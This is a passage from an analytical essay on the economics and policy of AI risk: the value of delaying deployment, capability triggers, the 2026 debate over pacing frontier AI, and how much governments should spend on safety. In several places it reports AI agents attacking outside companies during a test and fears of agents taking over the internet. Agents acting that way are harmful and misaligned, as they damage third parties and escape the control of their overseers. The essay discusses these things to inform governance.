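She can gain from waiting even if she doesn't dislike risk, since the calculation uses only averages. But the OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The gain can also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD cites, option value justified some extra conservation, but it mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary value correctly.

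Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or easily reverse the warming that happens without those cuts. If AI is delayed, a patient may die before a cure arrives, or a country may permanently lose its lead. Showing that a catastrophe would be permanent therefore isn't enough to justify waiting.

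Other dangers continue during a delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while a year's exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers adds only about 0.0001 percentage points. Natural dangers are therefore a poor reason to hurry, but man-made ones such as engineered pandemics might be a better reason.

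### How good does the evidence have to be?

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies deploy a new AI system. Deployment has a value of 100 if the system is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. The expected value of deploying now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is better than the zero from a ban.

The government could also wait for a year of tests, at the cost of a tenth of the benefit. If the tests catch every dangerous system, waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If they catch none, the government deploys the system anyway, a year late, and waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. Let s be the share of dangerous systems that the tests catch, and assume there are no false alarms. Waiting is then worth

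35.5 + 50s,

which is more than 45 if s is above 19%. A test that misses four dangerous systems out of five can be worth a year's delay, because a missed danger costs so much more than a late benefit.

The result depends on how likely the danger is:

| Chance of danger | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting for a perfect test | Share of dangerous systems a test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
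| 0.38% | 95.8 | 89.7 | Waiting never pays |
| 3% | 67 | 87.3 | 32% |
| 5% | 45 | 85.5 | 19% |
| 10% | −10 | 81 | 19% |
| 20% | −120 | 72 | 64% |

Someone who puts the danger at 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction, shouldn't wait even for a perfect test. As the danger grows, a less reliable test is enough to justify waiting, until the danger reaches about 9%. Above that, the test has to be more reliable again, because the government would ban an untested system and waiting helps only if the test is good enough to make deployment worthwhile.

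False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the chance of danger is 5%, and the tests detect half of the dangerous systems but also wrongly flag 18% of the safe ones, waiting is worth about 45, the same as deploying now.

A rival also makes waiting less valuable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another country deploys an untested system during the year, which exposes everyone to the 5% danger and leaves the cautious country with none of the benefits. Even with a perfect test, waiting is then worth only 0.7 × 85.5 − 0.3 × 50, or about 45. But this assumes that deploying first would stop the rival. If the rival would deploy its untested system anyway, going first doesn't remove that danger.

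### How fast should a risky technology spread?

Some industries can adopt a new technology while others wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a model in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. For instance, schools might find it impossible to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm pupils.

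The harm from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. People learn about the risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. An industry should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck after a disaster.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so every industry eventually switches.

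In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, twice a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to include lesser harms as well. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what they produce. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

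The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt it fully. If it improves by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

A technology that improves faster should take longer to spread, partly because its potential harm also grows faster. More of its value also lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. By the paper's formula, the first industries should still switch sooner with faster improvement, after about nine years instead of 18, but the most dangerous industries should wait longer.

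This result holds only if a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation prevents misuse. They assume that people learn equally fast however many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, trying it early in a few industries may be better.

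The 40 or 60 years are not a timetable for AI. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so delaying adoption sacrifices no benefits at first. The technology in the model also can't harm an industry that hasn't adopted it, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during a test. The paper is more useful for its general point that option value can justify a slow start in the most dangerous uses without delaying the rest.

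Without regulation, companies would adopt advanced AI too quickly because they bear only part of the harm it causes. A social media platform, for example, might profit from disinformation that damages democracy. Separate taxes for each industry could correct this, but setting them would require detailed knowledge of the damage. A simpler rule would ban the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

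### The evidence dilemma

In these examples, waiting means holding AI back, but in politics it often means delaying regulation while companies continue developing AI. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may waste effort on useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late.

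Which mistake is worse depends on how likely the evidence is to arrive in time. Suppose a measure costs 10 and would prevent 90% of a loss of 1,000, which has a 5% chance of happening. Adopting it now is worth 0.05 × 900 − 10 = 35. A government that waits pays the 10 only if the danger turns out to be real. But if the evidence comes too late, the measure is useless. Let w be the chance that evidence of a real danger comes in time. Waiting is then worth

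0.05 × w × (900 − 10) = 44.5w.

If the danger has a 5% chance, the government should wait only if w is above about 79%. If the chance is 1.5%, that threshold falls to 26%. So two people who expect the same warnings can reasonably disagree about whether to wait for them, because they may disagree about how likely the danger is.

Both sides of the debate can appeal to option value. Sceptics say that governments rarely abolish a bureaucracy, and worried researchers say that nobody can recall a superintelligence. Policymakers can better compare particular measures by how easily each could be reversed. A legislature can easily repeal a rule that companies must report accidents, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A worldwide ban is harder to judge because, as Bostrom warns, governments might never lift it.

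### Rules that wait for a capability

One response to the dilemma is to adopt capability triggers, which are rules agreed now that start to apply only when AI can do some stated thing, such as carry out AI research without human help. People who think that is decades away give up little by accepting such a rule, because they don't expect it to apply soon, while people who expect it next year get a rule that is already in place.

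The trigger needs a reliable test for the capability and must leave enough time to respond. Suppose a dangerous AI would need four times the ability of today's best system, and the trigger is set at today's level. If ability doubles every six months, the government has a year to act. If AI speeds up its own development and ability doubles every two months, the government has only four months. A trigger that gives plenty of warning at the current pace can therefore give too little when progress speeds up and warning matters most.

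The measure also has to be ready to use. A rule that chips must report what they are used for is no help if nobody has built chips that can do so. Somebody needs the power to enforce the rule against a company that may lose billions by obeying it. And unless the rule states what evidence would lift the restriction, a restriction meant to be temporary could last indefinitely.

The number of calculations in a training run is easier to measure than an AI's abilities, so it could be used as the trigger instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes this approach because advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, which inspectors can monitor. The proposed limit is deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve, since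 the same number of calculations would produce a more capable AI.

### The 2026 dispute over pace

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

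Amodei's best argument is that researchers can now learn a lot by waiting. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when some people were already asking for one, because models then couldn't do most of the things that make AI dangerous. Studying them would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models are much more informative, so he thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

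An Anthropic co-founder wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to their pace, and governments to seek wider coordination. He didn't propose to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown wouldn't let China overtake the United States.

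The AI Futures Project had published a more ambitious plan in July. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a world that delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. They call this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to a Japanese summary in ITmedia (*「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*), in the plan the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, AI stays at or below the level of top human experts. Researchers then spend several years on alignment before governments relax the limits.

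The plan's best argument is that people could have most of the benefits of AI while they wait. Semafor's *View* makes a similar point, that today's AI could drive years of growth even if nobody improved it. If a year of testing reduced the benefit by 2% instead of 10%, the tests in the earlier example would need to catch only about 4% of dangerous systems to justify the delay.

However, the benefits could make changes during the waiting period hard to reverse. In the scenario, AI does about 85% of work by 2035. If a society discovered a serious problem then, it could hardly go back to employing people in those jobs.

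The plan also needs China to cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regime with China the plan's "linchpin", and Semafor compares the story to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside greed and politics. Kokotajlo answers, in Axios' *First look*, that it's worth recommending the right policy even to people who probably won't listen. That is fair, but a government also needs to know what to do if the other side refuses.

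Ord would go further and ban superintelligence. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in July, he says he prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, while a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case to end it. He thinks nobody has yet shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to build it. If politicians can't agree on what to do next, a pause would lead to a launch, while a moratorium would keep the ban in place. His argument is therefore good if a dangerous launch is harder to undo than an unnecessary ban.

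Ord accepts that a moratorium could backfire. People might rebel against it, chips could pile up, and many companies could gather just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. But a moratorium might also become normal and discourage investors from betting on superintelligence. If chips piled up, governments could restrict the few companies that make the essential chipmaking equipment.

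Ord also thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their bomber fleets but didn't trust each other. Someone thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that countries could destroy equal amounts of AI hardware in the same way. Hidden chips would be harder to count than bombers on a runway, so this could only be part of a solution.

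President Trump refused to slow down because, as Alberto reports him saying in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, "whoever wins AI wins". The best case for the refusal is that losing the race could be as irreversible as a catastrophe. If the first country to build very powerful AI gained a lasting military advantage, and China ignored an American slowdown, China could permanently control the world's most important technology. Chinese reactions gave this fear some support. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

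Trump's argument is much weaker against a slowdown that China joins. It also assumes that the winner could control the AI it had built, which would require solving the alignment problem. A misaligned AI would leave both the United States and China worse off, and Ord doubts that either country could safely use superintelligence to disarm the other.

### From speeches to waiting periods

The White House did change its position slightly. Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that the fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping. The two countries later took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the recommended measures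 limit how fast companies develop AI.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to develop later models, and a government agency could extend the period. This is a capability trigger with a fixed delay, so people would have time to study each such model without first having to prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version itself.

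The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland (2026) welcomes waiting periods but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Nearly all white-collar work would become automatable 3.5 to five months later. A 14-day waiting period would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain, but they rest on the generous assumptions that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

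Lifland also doubts that rules requiring safeguards to match a model's dangerous capabilities are the right way to slow down now. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He supports letting governments block dangerous models, but expects disputes over which ones are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

The deeper disagreement is about how long researchers need. Amodei hopes that a year or two will make a large difference, whereas Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. Suppose deployment again has a 5% chance of disaster, but each year's delay reduces the benefit by only 1%. If every year of research removes a tenth of the original danger, waiting one year raises the value of deployment from 45 to about 49, and waiting ten years raises it to 85.5. If the first year instead removed 60% of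 the danger, waiting that one year would raise the value to about 74. Slowing down is worthwhile under both forecasts, but most of the gain depends on a long delay only under Lifland's.

America's lead over China is much shorter than ten years, so Lifland thinks a long delay would probably require an international agreement. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

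Mowshowitz isn't reassured, and in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or why Amodei would notice in time if he were wrong. He thinks companies could game their risk assessments, and that outside evaluators don't have the full access they were promised. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. A clear answer would distinguish Amodei's fear of losing to China from his reluctance to delay the benefits of AI.

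## How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

Governments that can't agree on how fast AI should develop can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much the United States should spend to make extinction less likely. He used his earlier model to study whether people should use a dangerous AI at all, but here he assumes that companies will build it. Under his central assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year) every year for ten years, which is nearly as much as Americans spend on health care.

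The figure appears to be far too high because of a units error. The model is still useful because it shows what the right amount to spend depends on.

### What Covid-19 suggests

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and its mortality rate was about 0.3%. People stayed at home to avoid it, businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Jones treats that loss as money Americans "spent" on protection. Many experts think AI has at least a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade or so. If they are right, a similar sum might be worth spending to reduce that risk.

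Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and Covid differs from AI. Avoiding a crowded bar in 2020 immediately lowered a person's own risk. AI safety research may achieve nothing, and if it succeeds, it also protects people who didn't pay for it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out in his conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, that Covid's deaths and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear, while neither is clear for AI. He suggests climate change as another comparison, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

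Jones prefers to start from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 20 years away, people could pay $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. But these amounts are the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and no option on offer would do that.

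### How the model works

In the model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the more people have spent, the less likely it is to kill them. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in extra chance of survival:

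u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Here u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption, −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar of safety spending lowers the risk, and βV is the value today of her life after the danger has passed. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

To estimate the share of GDP worth spending, we can multiply the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The estimate is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

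For more exact results, he has to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes that

δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^g],

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, g is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. At baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, and φ and ξ are both a half. Spending a whole year's GDP would then cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%.

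A typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40 when the danger arrives, so Jones reduces the value of her life to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 years of consumption. He gives no weight to future generations except in the last row of the table.

| Assumptions | Share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
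| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four-fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

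Nobody knows the true values of the model's main inputs, so Jones also ran it 10 million times, drawing each of them at random from a range. The risk, for instance, could be anything from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs where the best amount was zero fell to 13%.

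### When the model says to spend nothing

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it gains. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where T is the number of years until the danger and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of consumption. At baseline W is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and ξ × T is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The product is 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If either the risk or the effectiveness were five times smaller, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing.

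With the other baseline values fixed, the product is 5 × 0.5 × 120 × δ₀ = 300δ₀, which equals 1 at a threshold risk of about 0.33%. The 5 is an approximation, and the exact number, 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9, gives a threshold of 0.24%. So according to the model, the United States should start spending once the ten-year risk exceeds roughly a quarter to a third of one per cent.

### A missing factor of ten

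The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even removing the half of the risk that can be removed would be worth only $50,000.

The likely cause is that a period in the model lasts ten years. A footnote treats a year's GDP as one-tenth of a period's income, so a life worth 120 years of consumption should count as 12 periods' worth, but the calculation uses 120. It therefore compares the full benefit of the spending with a tenth of the cost. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat the results, and the abstract of the published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

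If the cost is counted in full, the first dollar spent in the baseline case brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. The risk must exceed about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile, ten times the previous threshold. By a rough calculation using Jones's ranges, the best amount would be zero in about five-sixths of the random runs, instead of a third.

Jones's recommended shares of GDP still apply to people who think the risk is higher than he assumes. For a danger ten years away, the corrected model gives the same share at a 10% risk as the original gives at 1%. The table shows the corrected shares for different estimates of the risk and of how much spending a year's GDP could reduce it.

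| Risk over ten years | A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0 | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 10.5% |

If money is very effective, the country can spend less, because it finishes most of the job cheaply.

### Does money buy safety?

No data support any of these values for effectiveness. Nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, or measured how much a smaller sum lowered the risk of extinction. Jones therefore tries nearly every value between 0 and 99%, which is honest, but averaging over them reveals little about the true value.

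The shape of the curve relating spending to risk matters as much as the number. At baseline, a $10 billion programme would remove only about 0.01% of the risk, because $10 billion is a tiny share of a year's GDP. That seems pessimistic for a field where little has been tried. Jones's rougher calculation assumes that each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, however little people spend now, so the first few billion dollars reduce the risk much more than later ones. If the cost is counted over ten years, the 1.8% from that calculation becomes 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

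At the same 1% risk, one assumption from the paper supports spending nothing and another $56 billion a year. Jones calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". The rougher calculation would support that much only if the risk were about 1.8%, or if the spending were nearly twice as effective as he assumes.

Money may also take years to have an effect. At a generous $1 million a year for each researcher and the computers they need, 1% of American GDP would pay for about 310,000 people. Only a few thousand work on these problems now, and it takes years to train more. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of GDP, and both had a much clearer goal. A government that tried to spend 1% next year would probably bid up salaries and pay for a lot of other work relabelled as safety research.

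Lashkari asks whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies build AI. If a government requires six months of tests before a release, the largest cost may be the delay, which doesn't appear in any safety budget. Some research also contributes to both safety and development, since an AI that follows instructions more reliably is safer and sells better.

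Other countries and companies can undo part of what one country achieves. If a third of the risk comes from developers who ignore American safety research, the best American programme can remove at most two-thirds of it. Companies racing each other might also respond to better safety techniques by releasing more powerful systems sooner. But published discoveries are free to copy, so American research could also reduce the danger from Chinese AI.

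Lashkari would also like the model to allow for people who dislike not knowing the odds. They might use a form of maximin, judging each policy by the worst plausible odds. If they are unsure only about the size of the risk, this is a reason to spend more. But if they also doubt that spending works, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, and then they should spend nothing.

Jones's suggestion that people learn as they go is more helpful. His model fixes one level of spending for the whole period, but a real government can spend $5 billion, see the results, and then decide about the next $50 billion. The early spending would be worth more than its direct effect on the risk, because it would also provide some evidence of how well such spending works.

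He also quotes critics of the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, including one who calls the survey part of "a well-funded panic campaign". Their criticism matters less because Jones's baseline risk of 1% is well below the survey's median.

### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid Jones's problem by starting with a list of measures and their prices. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the test that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules.

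They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at 17% or more over a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

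Their measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they expect them to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 5/9 of that, because five billion is at least 5/9 of the world's population. With 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years:

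181,500 × $7 million / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone justify the cost of the measures. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

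The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, if we imagine a huge number of worlds that might be ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call that a low bar, but they don't show that the measures clear it. To be worth $400 billion, the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in about one in 1,600 worlds.

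Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. Nearly $300 billion would go to biological defences, including a network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. The full calculation is therefore mostly about pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley say that preventing another Covid-19 would be enough to justify the biological spending.

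The AI part is easier to defend on its own. By their method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% a decade, so the programme would have to remove only about 1/700 of that risk. If the risk were 0.05% a decade, closer to the superforecasters' estimate, it would have to remove about 3%. Neither reduction seems impossible for ten years of well-run research, though Jones's baseline curve implies $10 billion would achieve less than either.

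One objection is that $7 million is too much to spend to save a life. Health economists often put a price on each extra year of healthy life instead. At $100,000 a year, the benefit of the whole list of measures falls to $412 billion, barely covering the cost. At $50,000, a standard that Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, the benefit would be about half the cost unless the measures worked better than the two cautiously assume.

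Governments seem to value lives even less when the threat is extinction. According to *i think we will be ok*, Joshua Gans's account of the conference, the economist Judy Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from spending on asteroid defence. At that value, the $646 billion would fall to $69 billion. But what politicians choose to pay for may not be what citizens want. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Low spending on asteroids could be another example of the neglect that Shulman and Thornley complain about.

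Others object that the calculation, like Bostrom's, treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths. It leaves out the future generations who would never live and the loss of everything past generations built. Shulman and Thornley answer that a government acting on the overwhelming importance of future people would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, for example, and voters would vote it out of office.

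They also think the extra sacrifice would achieve little, since the best measures already pass the ordinary test and further measures often duplicate their effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, and so would an early warning system that halves the second. But once a country has one, adding the other cuts the risk by only another quarter of a point.

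Shulman and Thornley would still let the government spend what citizens are willing to pay to protect future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. This is a reasonable compromise in a democracy, but it leaves future people dependent on the generosity of people alive today, which is what the objectors dislike.

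A more practical objection is that benefit-cost ratios persuade very few voters. That doesn't affect which measures are worth funding. Civil servants can use the benefit-cost test to choose measures, and politicians can defend those measures in whatever terms people find persuasive.

### What people spend now

Estimates of current spending on AI safety are poor. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year, but they support this with Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020, and the field has grown a lot since then. 80,000 Hours estimates that a "few thousand" people now work on the most serious dangers from AI. If that means 3,000 people, and each costs $300,000 a year (a guess), the total is about $900 million. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

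Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than the year before. Much of this is for data centres and their chips. For every dollar spent on safety, the four companies planned to spend about $800 on buildings and equipment, or more than $7,000 if the older estimate of safety spending is right.

The comparison is rough because some of the $725 billion has little to do with advanced AI, and safety researchers use the same data centres as everyone else. The large gap between the two sums shows that the industry could afford to spend far more on safety, but not that either sum is wrong. Diverting 1% of the planned capital spending would raise about $7 billion a year, roughly eight times the higher estimate of what safety gets now.

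In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now". His model doesn't establish that, because the optimal amount in it can be zero when the cost is counted properly. He is still probably right if the first few billions are anywhere near as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research, though a country that did so alone might drive some data centres abroad.

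### Competing with other catastrophes

The calculations so far compare a measure's benefits with its cost, assuming nothing else changes. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that this can give the wrong answer when there are several large threats. Even if preventing each one is worthwhile on its own, a society may be better off leaving some of them alone.

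Suppose two threats would each reduce what people can consume, and people would give up 50% of their consumption for ever to remove either one. Preventing each costs 40%, so each passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. With a standard assumption about how much extra money matters to richer and poorer people (γ = 2 in Jones's earlier model), they would give up only 67% to remove both. Preventing both costs 64%, since the second programme takes 40% of the 60% that the first leaves. Removing one threat makes people 20% better off, measured in consumption, than doing nothing, while removing both makes them only 8% better off, so they should prevent only one.

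A government can safely judge programmes separately if each costs only a few hundredths of 1% of income, as a $10 billion research programme does. But it couldn't spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk from AI, and similar sums on the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, just because each programme had passed a separate test.

Reducing one extinction risk also makes work on another slightly more valuable, even though the two compete for money. Suppose AI and an engineered pandemic each have an independent 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving both is then 81%. Removing the AI risk raises it to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points. Removing the pandemic risk afterwards adds ten points, because people saved from the pandemic no longer risk dying from AI.

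A funder who can give money anywhere in the world has a tougher comparison to make, because the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the value American regulators put on one. At that price, $10 billion would save two million people, although the charities' costs would probably rise if they received that much. A $10 billion AI programme would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.025 percentage points to save as many of the eight billion people alive today, on average. That is a fortieth of a 1% risk, and about 16 times the reduction that would justify the same spending to an American agency using Shulman and Thornley's method. A funder who gives weight to future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

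### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics worry less about money than about attention. They say that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased loan decisions or fake pornographic images. The worry is reasonable, because a legislature has limited time in each session.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with.

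This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people reading a few headlines don't face the limits of a committee that can pass only one AI bill this year. Grants can also compete directly, if a foundation funds work on extinction by cutting its programme on discrimination. There is little need for such cuts at the present scale, since the higher estimate of spending on AI safety is about $3 a year for each American, and governments could double it without taking anything from work on present harms.

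## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

A government that has decided how much to spend on AI safety also has to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. If transformative AI is two years away, an emergency plan for dealing with a dangerous system could matter a great deal, but a new university course would produce its first graduates too late. If it is 20 years away, some of those graduates could be running the agencies that regulate AI, and today's emergency plan would be long out of date.

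### Why one date isn't enough

In March 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides this forecast into American presidential terms. The chance of arrival is 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A president who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier, which changes the percentages but still leaves several terms to prepare for.

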